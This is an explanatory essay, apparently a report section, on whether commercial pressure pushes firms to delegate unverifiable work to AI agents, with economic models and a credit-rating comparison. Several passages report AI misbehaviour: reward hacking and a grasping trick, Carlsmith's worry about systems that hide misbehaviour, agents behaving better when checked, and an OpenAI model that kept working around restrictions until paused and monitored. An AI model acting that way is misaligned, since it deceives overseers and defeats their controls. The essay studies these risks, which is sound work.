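Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges companies $0.99 each time its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's request. It counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". If the customer asks a follow-up question or asks for a person, Intercom can tell that they still need help. Companies pay at most once per conversation.

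Much of a company's bill for Fin depends on counting customers' silence as success. Suppose Fin closes 700 conversations in a week, 200 with a thank-you and 500 in silence, and one in five of the silent customers had given up. The company pays $693 for 600 solved requests, or about $1.16 each instead of $0.99. The higher price matters less than the 100 customers who left without help but were counted as successes.

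Charging this way encourages the seller to make the agent better at answering, but also to make it tedious to reach a person. A company can test for this by contacting a few hundred silent customers. As with the retailer's refunds, sampling works because the requests are frequent and similar.

Zendesk, a competitor, announced in May 2026 that it would charge only for verified resolutions, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*. Robylon (2026), another vendor, says that for email and web forms Zendesk waits for 72 hours without activity before counting a request as resolved. The customer must also have given positive feedback or none, no human agent can have replied, and a second AI model must judge from the transcript that the answer was relevant. The transcript can show that the AI agent promised a refund but not that the money arrived. Zendesk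 says that definitions of a resolution vary widely across the market.

Intercom has also widened what it charges for. It now bills for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin completes an action that Intercom's client configured, including a procedure that ends by handing the customer to a person. A handoff can be what the customer needs, and both companies can easily confirm that it happened, but it is weaker evidence that anyone solved the problem.

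Paying by result therefore suits some work that is easy to check, but sellers can sell AI without it. Software is among the easiest work to check, yet the company with the doubling target paid for Claude Code mostly by usage, whether or not the code was good.

### What people use Claude Code for

Delegation to Claude Code does not seem to be staying with checkable work. When Claude Code repairs broken code, the user can see the fault beforehand and confirm afterwards that it has gone, although the repair may break something else. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, repairs fell from 33% to 19% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while running software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, became more common. Writing documents and analysing data together doubled from about 10% to 20% of sessions.

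Some of these tasks are no harder to check than repairs. Someone who deploys a program usually finds out quickly whether it runs, though undoing a bad deployment can be difficult. Data analysis varies more in how hard it is to check. If an agent double-counts customers who have two addresses, the revenue total is too high but nothing crashes. An analyst who knows the total from the accounts will notice in a minute, but one who doesn't may have to retrace the calculation. Writing varies in the same way. For example, a meeting summary is easier to check for someone who was there.

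Anthropic classified sessions by activity, not by how hard the results are to check, so its data can't show whether delegation will stay with tasks that are easy to check. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code and about 30% of sessions overall, so the rate for their other sessions must have been below 30%. For people in other jobs, the rates were 29% and 26%. This could mean that work without code is harder to confirm. But Anthropic counts passing tests and saved code changes as evidence of success, and a memo can't produce either, so the method may explain the difference.

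People may also have delegated more repairs even as the share of repairs fell. If the number of sessions grew by more than about 74% over the seven months, Claude Code did more repairs in April than in October. That much growth is plausible because, according to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Better models may also leave fewer faults to repair. The mix of users also changed, with management, sales and legal workers, who bring different work, growing fastest outside software.

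The jobs also got bigger. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. For repairs alone, it rose by about 32%. These estimates are rough, and the price of a job doesn't measure how much would be lost if it went wrong. Together, the figures suggest that people have begun delegating more than repairs while still delegating repairs.

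### Law, consulting, medicine and research

Evidence from other professions consists mostly of individual cases, which show where delegation has gone but not how common it is.

Sullivan & Cromwell missed invented citations in its own court filing, even though they were easy to check. An easy check protects the buyer only if somebody does it. Deloitte used generative AI on a government consulting report whose recommendations officials could not quickly test.

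Medicine offers more support for the thesis. Sweden paid for a large randomised trial of AI in mammography, and radiologists continued to read the scans. The potential harm was large, and health authorities are used to demanding this kind of evidence. Administrative work in medicine faces less scrutiny. The team whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment uses it even though the team learns of mistakes only after they have done harm.

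Lean gives mathematicians an excellent and easy way to check proofs, yet OpenAI published results without a complete Lean proof for more than half of the problems it claimed to have solved in October, leaving specialists to read the arguments. Its researchers also give agents tasks of four to eight hours, which the agents completed only 35% of the time. OpenAI may be unusual, since it has experts who can judge such work and a reason to test its models on it.

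### When delegating without a check pays

A buyer who prefers checkable work may still delegate work she can't check. For example, the 8-hour task costs $800 by hand and $20 with an agent. In one version, a free test catches 90% of failures, and a person redoes the work when the test finds a failure. In the other, no useful check exists. The table shows how much the buyer saves by choosing the cheapest option instead of always doing the task by hand.

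| Loss from an uncaught failure | Agent's success rate | Saving with the free test | Saving with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 80% | $576 | $180 |
| $3,000 | 95% | $729 | $630 |
| $10,000 | 80% | $436 | $0 (work by hand) |
| $10,000 | 95% | $694 | $280 |

The checkable task always saves more, as the thesis predicts. But the buyer has good reason to delegate both tasks in three of the four cases. Without a check, delegating beats working by hand when

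L < (wT − A) / (1 − p)

where L is the loss from an uncaught failure, wT the cost of doing the task by hand, A the agent's price and p its success rate. The limit is $3,900 at 80% success and $15,600 at 95%. More reliable agents therefore make it worthwhile to delegate more work that nobody checks.

This assumes the buyer knows p, which is hard to learn without checking. She may also mistake a proxy for a check. Anna, the condo seller, could confirm that the agent had covered both her dates, and a company can confirm that its customers stopped writing. Buyers who act on such evidence will believe they are delegating only work they can check.

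### Practising on one task and working on another

Verifier's law is about training, where a computer has to score many attempts, whereas the buyer only has to judge the result she receives. A blogger named Kim (not the Kim whose team compared models' wrong answers) distinguishes two situations. In one, the task itself comes with a check, such as the tests included with a coding job. In the other, the developer trains a model on related problems that have an answer key, such as past maths competitions, and the model can then work on new problems that have no key.

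AI can become good at work that its buyers can't check if skill carries over from the practice problems. Some skill seems to carry over. In GDPval, experts judged that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat a professional's work in nearly half of the comparisons, on tasks that no program could score. But the transfer is incomplete. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents did all the engineering for two research papers, and they chose data poorly and made weak arguments. Those skills are much harder to score automatically than engineering.

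Partial transfer is awkward for the buyer. If an agent succeeds two times in three on work she can't check, she gets enough good results to keep using it, but she can't tell which third to reject. If the agent were hopeless at such work, she would soon stop using it.

### Making tasks checkable

Buyers can also change a task to make it easier to check. Anthropic mentions lawyers who build a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. If there are 200 contracts and each takes half an hour to read, a lawyer could read 20, compare her findings with the script's output, and use the script on the rest if they match. She would spend 10 hours reading instead of 100.

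However, the script only checks whether a clause is there. It would pass a clause that is badly drafted or that suits the other side better than the client. A lawyer reading the contract might have noticed either problem without being asked. Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system, so a passing result also partly reflects what one person thought to test.

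Redesigning a task to make it easier to check works well when the parts left out don't matter much or someone else handles them. For example, a company considering a new market could ask an agent for a list of competitors' prices, with a source for each, instead of a strategy. An employee could confirm the list in an afternoon, but the company would still have to decide whether to enter the market.

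## Does commercial pressure push delegation past what customers can confirm?

A company that gets a sourced list of competitors' prices from an agent still has to decide whether to enter the market. It may be tempted to hand that decision over too, especially once a rival has done so. Some researchers expect buyers to give in to this temptation often, because delegation saves money at once, while the harm from unchecked work comes late or falls on other people. If they are right, delegation won't stay with tasks that are cheap to check. The argument has five steps:

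| Step | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Delegating longer tasks pays | Measured in software, mostly as output and spending, not profit |
| For some tasks, checking costs more than the buyer will spend | Measured for a few kinds of work, modelled for the rest |
| Buyers delegate these tasks anyway, because rivals do, because others bear part of the loss, or because the employee who decides isn't the one harmed | Measurements of thin checking, but only models of its causes |
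| Nobody catches a system whose aims differ from the buyer's | Measured for ordinary faults, conjectured for aims |
| Useful but misaligned systems therefore stay in use | Conjectured |

A misaligned system pursues something other than what its buyer or developer intended. The term covers anything from a coding agent that games its tests to a system that deceives the people who run it.

### Why anyone would use a misaligned system

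The last two steps go back to Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021. Carlsmith worries about capable systems that make plans, understand their own situation, and would seek power in unintended ways under some conditions they meet in use. He asks why anyone would deploy such a system.

Carlsmith begins with the case against his own worry. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly. If developers can't give cleaning robots the right goals, the likely result is an unprofitable robot business rather than many cats killed by robots. Failures also cost the seller money. He cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

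These points apply mostly to systems that visibly misbehave. Carlsmith is more worried about systems that behave well whenever it is useful to them, which makes them "at least superficially attractive to use/deploy". His central worry is that such systems will be substantially easier to build than aligned ones, and that the people in charge will use them because of what those people believe and stand to gain.

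Training on people's ratings could produce such systems. In one early experiment, a system trained on human feedback to grasp objects learned to position its hand so that it only appeared to grasp them. People could spot that trick, but they may miss an equivalent one in 80 hours of work.

Carlsmith also thinks that systems with only short-term goals would be safer, because the benefits of deceiving people or gathering resources mostly come later. But he expects people to want long-term work automated, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments. A firm could keep a person in charge and delegate only the smaller pieces, but he expects competition to favour automating more of the work. He thinks that training on tasks with many steps is likely to produce long-term goals. If so, meeting buyers' demand for longer delegated tasks would make the systems riskier.

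*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses claims about misalignment alongside Carlsmith's premises. One of these claims is that some capable systems will learn goals that their designers specified but that differ from the intended goals in unforeseen ways. Evidence for this claim shows how a system could become misaligned, but not that buyers would keep paying for a misaligned system.

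The commercial argument rests on a weaker claim than Carlsmith's, because an agent that reports success too readily serves its buyer badly even if it doesn't seek power. That claim is easier to support, but evidence for it, such as METR's findings of reward hacking, doesn't show that systems seek power.

### What buyers gain by delegating longer tasks

Software companies clearly expect longer delegation to pay. At the company that doubled its pull requests, spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold in nine months. Sumner thought moving Bun to Rust would take three engineers a year, and the move cost a little over a quarter of what employing them for that year would have cost.

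The gains are much smaller when a person has to check the work, as with the professional in GDPval, who would have saved only about 44 of 404 minutes.

But the same GDPval figures show why people might skip the review. If the professional had sent off GPT-5's work unread, she would have saved nearly all of the 404 minutes, about nine times as much as she saved with review. In more than half of the comparisons, the deliverable would have been worse than a professional's. Someone whose employer measures speed would see the saving immediately, but might never hear about the difference in quality.

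### Pricing a check by its delay

Catalini and colleagues built their model around the second step, the cost of checking. For each task, they set

cost of verification = w · t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the checker's stock of relevant experience. They count the whole delay as a cost because whoever approves the work remains answerable for it until the result shows. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting. With the same checker, a security design whose flaws take two years to show costs 24 times as much to verify as one whose flaws show in a month.

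Hiring a more experienced checker doesn't always lower the cost of checking. If wages rise faster than experience, for example in proportion to experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience earns eight times as much. Each check then costs twice as much, even if it takes a quarter of the time.

In the model, an agent is worth using when it costs less than a person's wage, and a check is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay to verify the task. These two limits divide work into four zones. The zone names come from the paper, but the examples do not.

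| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Is checking affordable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Converting files when a test exists |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a market-entry strategy |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Building a partnership over many years |

As computing power grows, agents become cheaper than people at more tasks. The number of tasks that people can check depends on their experience, which grows slowly and may shrink if juniors lose the routine work that trains them. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the Runaway Risk Zone to expand.

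Task length doesn't appear in the formula. A ten-minute decision whose result takes five years to show costs far more to verify than three months of programming that a test can judge in a minute. If an 8-hour job and an 80-hour job both show their faults the next day, the formula gives them the same verification cost, even though the longer one has more to read. The model therefore predicts trouble for work with slow feedback, and for long work only if longer tasks also tend to have slower feedback, which Catalini and colleagues take for granted.

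The formula probably also overstates the cost of waiting. One engineer can be responsible for hundreds of designs at once, so a year of delay doesn't cost a year's wage per design. If waiting costs less than the formula implies, fewer tasks fall in the Runaway Risk Zone.

### What the model assumes about unchecked work

The core of the model assumes that agents do every task they can do more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone can afford to verify the result. Unverified deployment follows from this assumption, so the core doesn't explain why firms would use agents whose work they can't check.

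Catalini and colleagues give firms' reasons in a later part of the paper, which they present as a sketch. Each firm pays for its own checking, but some of the benefit goes to others, who can reuse its tools and learn from its findings. Each firm also feels only a fraction ϑ of the harm that unverified work does to society. It increases its checking effort v until

κ′(v) = ϑ · (1 − τ) · L · ∂s/∂V

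Here κ′(v) is the cost of a little more effort, τ is the degree of alignment, and L is the amount of work that agents do. The last term is how much a little more total effort V across all firms raises s, the share of work that somebody verifies. Someone acting for society as a whole would set ϑ to 1. If the cost of extra effort rises in proportion to effort, and everything else is equal, firms that bear a tenth of the harm do a tenth of the checking that would be best for society.

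The model also assumes that unverified work adds nothing to useful output. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people verify 40 of them, and τ is 0.9. The model counts the 40 verified units as output and a tenth of the other 60 as harmful waste. It counts the remaining 54 units as neither, although they match what people want.

Real buyers benefit from good work even when nobody checks it. In the earlier example with a 95% success rate and a possible loss of $3,000, delegating without a check saved the buyer $630 per task. Because the model leaves out such gains, it can't distinguish a sensible decision to skip a check from a reckless one. The model supports the claim that firms check too little when others bear the loss, but not an estimate of the total damage.

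### A worker who decides whether to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the case in which an employee decides and the employer bears most of the loss. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. When she delegates, the chance of success is

p = a + (1 − a) · φ · m

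where a is the AI's chance of success, m is hers, and φ is the chance that she detects an error, which rises with her effort and her detection skill. She chooses whatever is best for her, counting her own effort as a cost.

In the default example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. The next table shows the model's results for a worker with an execution efficiency of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means she needs less effort to do the task by hand.

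| Detection skill | What she does | Chance of success | Her payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without AI | Works by hand | 0.75 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Below about 0.18 | Delegates unchecked | 0.65 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | Delegates and checks | 0.71 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 | Delegates and checks | 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The low-skilled worker knows the AI's success rate exactly, and she doesn't check its work because checking isn't worth it to her. AI makes workers better off at every skill level, but the employer gains only when the worker's skill exceeds about 0.37.

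At this level of efficiency, she gradually checks more as her skill rises past 0.18. More efficient workers can switch abruptly between doing the task by hand and delegating it unchecked. With a detection skill of 0.1, a worker whose efficiency is 0.73 does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. At 0.71 she delegates everything unchecked, and her success rate drops to 65%. The switch is sudden because her payoff is linear in the share of work she delegates, so the best share is all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster than that share, some workers delegate only part of the work and the switch becomes smoother.

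A better AI can also lead to worse results. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a detection skill of 0.1 works by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she delegates without checking, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This harm ends once the AI succeeds more often than she does, because delegating unchecked then raises the success rate.

Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make these effects visible, so the numbers don't show how common the effects are. They also apply the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI help, and took about a third less time with the help. The AI alone got 14 right. These results fit the model's account of faster but slightly worse work, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues say the exercise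 shows how to connect the model to data but doesn't validate the model.

In the model, a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 would never delegate without checking if she had the employer's full stakes in success and failure. She would work by hand if her detection skill was below about 0.11, and otherwise she would delegate and check. Paying her for checking might also change her choice, but the employer would have to see how much she actually checked. Paying for recorded approvals would reward her for clicking "approve" whether or not she had checked.

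### When rivals skip the check

Huang and colleagues' model leaves out competition, which could push firms to check less. Suppose two accounting firms each spend $200 reviewing every tax return that an agent prepares. If clients can't tell whether a return was reviewed, one firm can drop the review, lower its price by up to $200 and win clients from the other. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of "lemons market", in which cheap unaudited work drives out careful work because buyers can't tell them apart.

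Careful firms can compete by giving clients reasons to trust their work. The accounting firm could promise to pay any penalty that results from its mistakes, which would be expensive if it skipped the review. It could also hire an outside auditor, or rely on its reputation if clients soon hear about rivals' errors. Zendesk advertises that it charges only for verified resolutions, so some sellers think buyers will pay for proof. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken checking when faults stay hidden for years and a guarantee would be hard to enforce.

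The evidence of light checking doesn't establish that competition causes it. The chief technology officer at the company with the doubling target set it himself, and the records don't show whether competitors influenced him. Anthropic's testers faced no competitor and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A better test would compare how much firms check before and after a direct competitor cuts its own review.

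### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for the harm they cause would counter the pressure to skip checks. Suppose a task has a 5% chance of a failure that does $50,000 of harm, and a $1,500 review would catch 90% of failures. The review prevents $2,250 of harm on average, which is more than it costs. But a firm that bears only 10% of the harm saves $225 on average by reviewing, so it will skip the review. It will review once it bears more than two-thirds of the harm.

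Catalini and colleagues model liability as an increase in the verification budget, which makes it possible to check more tasks. They predict that sellers will insure the results of AI work, but they don't examine any insurance policies.

Common commercial terms provide much weaker protection. Intercom doesn't charge its $0.99 when Fin fails to resolve a request, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee for the report with invented sources. Such terms waive or refund some or all of the price, which may be far less than the loss. If the agent in the earlier example charged $20 and its mistake cost the buyer $5,000, a full refund would cover 0.4% of the loss.

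The law doesn't cover every loss either. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage. A company can't use it to recover profits lost by following a bad strategy.

Insurance can discourage bad delegation without anyone checking each task. If an agent fails one time in five and each failure loses $5,000, an insurer must charge at least $1,000 per task to break even, which is more than the $800 it costs to do the 8-hour task by hand. If the agent fails one time in 20, the insurer must charge at least $250, so the buyer would do better to delegate and insure even if the insurer added a large margin.

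An insurer can also spread the cost of measuring how often an agent fails. At $100 an hour, examining 3,000 similar tasks for half an hour each costs $150,000. Few buyers would pay that alone, but split among 1,000 clients it comes to $150 each.

Insurance works less well for the tasks that cause most concern. If faults take five years to show, the insurer has to set prices for five years before it learns whether they were too low. Failures may also come all at once, because many buyers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss in a given year. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never pay more than $1 million, the cost of 20 claims. If one flaw affects every firm, the average is still ten claims a year, but each year there is a 1% chance of paying $50 million. The insurer would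 have to hold enough money for that, or exclude such failures from the policy.

### OpenAI's pause

Firms sometimes stop using a valuable system when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed, so OpenAI paused access.

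The company's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time. It found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It added a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can pause the work and alert the user. It also turned the incidents into new tests, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember its instructions, because the company's models had become worse at this over long runs.

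To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

The pause is good evidence against the idea that firms will always keep a useful system running. It is weaker evidence about customers because OpenAI, unlike most buyers, had built the model, could read its full record and could retrain it. OpenAI would also have borne much of any harm. The account is OpenAI's own, and it does not give the number of actions the monitor caught or the number of false alarms.

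False alarms could also bring back commercial pressure. OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection. Users notice needless interruptions but may never notice an unwanted action that the monitor misses. A seller that responds mainly to complaints would therefore tend to make its monitor too lenient.

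Evidence that other firms are restoring human approval is weak. More companies planned to keep it in VentureBeat's August survey than in its July survey, but the two surveys had different respondents, and Anthropic made automated checks the default in Claude Code in August.

### How long a misaligned system could stay in use

In at least one of the incidents, OpenAI's model openly told the user that it was getting around a control. Carlsmith worries about systems that would hide such behaviour. He expects that, other things being equal, systems that are better at predicting the consequences of their actions will do fewer things that lead people to correct them, though he adds that people may also get better at detecting bad behaviour. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can act on misbehaviour it sees, but not how much the company would have missed if the model had concealed its actions.

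Even without concealment, a misaligned system could stay in use for a long time if it does few tasks. Suppose an agent acts against its buyer's interests in one task in 1,000, and checks catch 30% of these cases. On average, the buyer would catch the first one after about 3,300 tasks. A retailer that uses the agent for a million refunds a year would do that many in a little over a day. A company that gives it 50 long projects a year would need about 67 years, and the seller would replace the model long before then.

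A buyer whose agent nearly always does well also has reason to check less often, as the principal does in Aghion and Tirole's model, and this would lengthen the wait. If the agent behaved better when it expected a check, the catch rate would be even lower. Unannounced random checks would help with that problem, but the number of projects would still be small.

The company with 50 projects also suffers little, since it can expect one bad case every 20 years, but whether it should worry depends on how much damage a single case could do. The total across all buyers may matter more. If 10,000 companies each gave the agent 50 projects a year, it would act against its buyers about 500 times a year. The companies would catch about 150 of these cases, and nearly all of those that caught any would catch only one. Each could reasonably treat its case as an isolated mistake unless the seller, an insurer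 or a regulator collected the reports.

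## Structured securities and credit ratings before 2008

Before 2008, investors bought huge amounts of securities that they could not check. Many relied on credit ratings, which are agencies' judgments of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes, instead of examining the loans. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a 2010 staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's, one of the three large rating agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans between 2000 and 2007. It also rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of which held those mortgage securities.

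### How risky loans became safe securities

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) describes two steps in creating structured securities. First, a separate company buys a pool of loans and pays for them by issuing securities. It then ranks the securities in classes called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the junior ones are wiped out.

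In their smallest example, the pool holds two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche pays only if neither defaults, and the senior tranche pays unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior tranche 19%. A bank can pool that junior tranche with the junior tranche of a second such pool and divide the new pool into senior and junior tranches. The new senior tranche fails 3.6% of the time, although it is backed entirely by junior tranches. A CDO built from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

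The same arithmetic works for larger pools. Suppose a pool has 100 independent loans, and the senior tranche loses money if more than 10 default. With a default rate of p, the chance of this is

1 − Σ C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 10

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans from 100.

| Default rate of each loan | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
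|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 7.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 42% |

Doubling the default rate makes a loss on the senior tranche about 36 times as likely. Fitch, another of the three agencies, put the ten-year default rate of corporate bonds rated AAA, its highest grade, at 0.19%. A real AAA tranche therefore needed a thicker cushion than the one in this example, but its rating depended on the estimated default rate in the same way.

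The table also assumes that one borrower's default doesn't make another's more likely. The blog post *Find the Mistake* criticises the economist Alex Tabarrok for leaving this assumption out of a very similar example. But a recession or a fall in house prices affects many borrowers at once. Suppose each loan has a 3% chance of default in good times and a 23% chance in bad times, and that bad times come one time in ten. The average default rate is still 5%, but the senior tranche now loses money about 10% of the time instead of 1%. The correlation between any two loans' defaults is only about 0.08. An investor who watched such pools only in good times would have seen fewer defaults than she expected.

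Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.20 within its pool. The middle tranche of each pool earned BBB−, the lowest investment grade; grades below it are known as "junk". They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared, and 94% of it earned AAA. The next table shows how these ratings change if the 5% estimate is wrong.

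| True default rate | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared | Senior tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB range | AAA |
| 10% | A range | Below the rating scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | BBB range | Below the rating scale | B range |

The simulation understates the risk of the CDO-squared because it assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated, while real mortgage pools often held loans from the same regions and years. Rating agencies also had little history to estimate from, since large-scale lending to subprime borrowers (those with weak credit) was recent. The share of CDOs that held other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

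### The cost of looking inside

In his speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, estimated how many pages a diligent investor would have had to read. A mortgage security came with about 200 pages, a CDO holding 150 such securities required about 30,300, and a CDO-squared required more than a billion.

The last figure is much too high, because Haldane's formula multiplies the pages of one prospectus by the pages of another. A CDO-squared with a 300-page prospectus and 125 CDOs inside it would require

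300 + 125 × (300 + 150 × 200) ≈ 3.8 million pages

Reading that many pages at one a minute would take about 63,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Even the ordinary CDO would take about 500 hours to read, which would cost $50,000 at the $100 an hour used earlier. An investor who put $10 million into a AAA tranche that paid 0.2 percentage points more than a AAA corporate bond would earn an extra $20,000 a year, so the reading would cost her two and a half years of that extra income. Investors could have shared the cost, but each had a reason to let the others pay.

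Reading everything wouldn't have settled the main question of what would happen if house prices stopped rising. In March 2007, an employee of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch by phone what drove its ratings of subprime securities. Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage. If prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, it said, the model would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

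A phone call wouldn't have revealed a rigged selection of loans. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) imagine a seller who builds many CDOs from many groups of loans and knows which groups are bad. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, 100 of them bad, and each CDO holds one loan from each of 400 groups. For simplicity, suppose also that good loans default half the time and bad loans always default. The CDO pays nothing if more than 230 of its loans default. If the seller mixes the loans at random, a CDO contains about four bad ones and fails about 0.2% of the time. If the seller puts 60 bad loans in it, it fails 48% of the time.

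The buyer can't tell which loans are bad, so no single CDO looks suspicious. The only sign is that certain groups appear together in certain CDOs more often than chance would explain. A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every possible set of 100 groups, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ of them. Faster methods exist, but Arora and colleagues assume that none is fast enough to tell a carefully rigged collection from a random one. Computer scientists widely believe this, though it is a more specialised assumption than P ≠ NP. It also covers only certain combinations of parameters, so a small or crude scheme might be easy to find.

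The result also depends on a seller who knows which loans are bad and offers many CDOs at once. The harm is smaller for ordinary tranches, whose payments shrink gradually, than for a security that pays nothing past a threshold. Arora and colleagues also show that sellers could design tamper-proof securities in their simple setting. They don't claim that anyone rigged pools this way, and they expect this to be hard to test on past data, partly because the market wasn't transparent.

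Sellers may not have needed a sophisticated method to mislead buyers. A shorter 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* mentions Abacus, a security sold by Goldman Sachs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the bank had worked with an investor to pick particularly bad mortgages, which the investor was betting against. Two European banks that didn't know about the investor's role lost almost $1 billion within months.

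### Ratings paid for by sellers

The issuers of the securities paid for the ratings, a form of the bonding that Jensen and Meckling described. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products, according to an April 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst at one agency who wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it" and complained that the agency's model missed half of the deal's risk.

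Regulators gave banks a reason to want high ratings whether or not they were accurate. Banks have to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. International rules required only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2023) reports that a US regulation, the Recourse Rule, also lowered the capital that large banks needed for the highest-rated tranches of CDOs backed by other securities.

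Sellers could also approach several agencies and buy the most favourable rating. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a senior tranche needs a 12% cushion beneath it, and three agencies independently estimate the cushion needed, with a typical error of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the three estimates averages about 10.3%, so a seller who always picks it has too thin a cushion on average.

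*Rating Shopping or Catering?* gives evidence that the agencies also adjusted to one another. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about how closely defaults would be correlated, and even about the quality of the loans, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each agency raised its ratings beyond what its model implied when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors paid extra for the second rating. There is some evidence of rating shopping, however. Among CDOs backed by other securities, tranches with a single rating were more likely to lose it by January 2008, as one would expect if sellers had hidden a second agency's doubts.

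Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and found that a leading agency often allowed larger AAA tranches than its main model did. In an earlier draft, they put the average difference at 12.1%. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments and later the most severe downgrades. The model's own results turned out to be more accurate than the adjusted ratings, although an analyst who knows something the model leaves out could improve a rating by adjusting it.

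Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. The agency was more likely to later downgrade CDOs with the more favourable assumptions.

### The downgrades

Moody's gave 9,029 mortgage securities a AAA rating in 2006, more than 30 every working day, according to a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing statement quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. In 2007, Merrill Lynch created collateralized debt obligations with 30 AAA tranches backed by other securities, and 27 of those tranches fell to junk.

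The 83% counts downgrades, not losses. It includes securities that fell by only a grade or two, some of which may have paid in full. But the downgrades mattered to banks that had relied on AAA ratings to keep their capital requirements low, and to investors who were allowed to hold only highly rated securities.

A Senate panel concluded that the sudden downgrades of structured securities, more than any other single event, triggered the crisis, Banker & Tradesman reported. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the collapse of the housing bubble the spark. The two accounts are compatible, because the rating agencies had to downgrade the securities when borrowers stopped paying.

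### Why so many buyers were wrong

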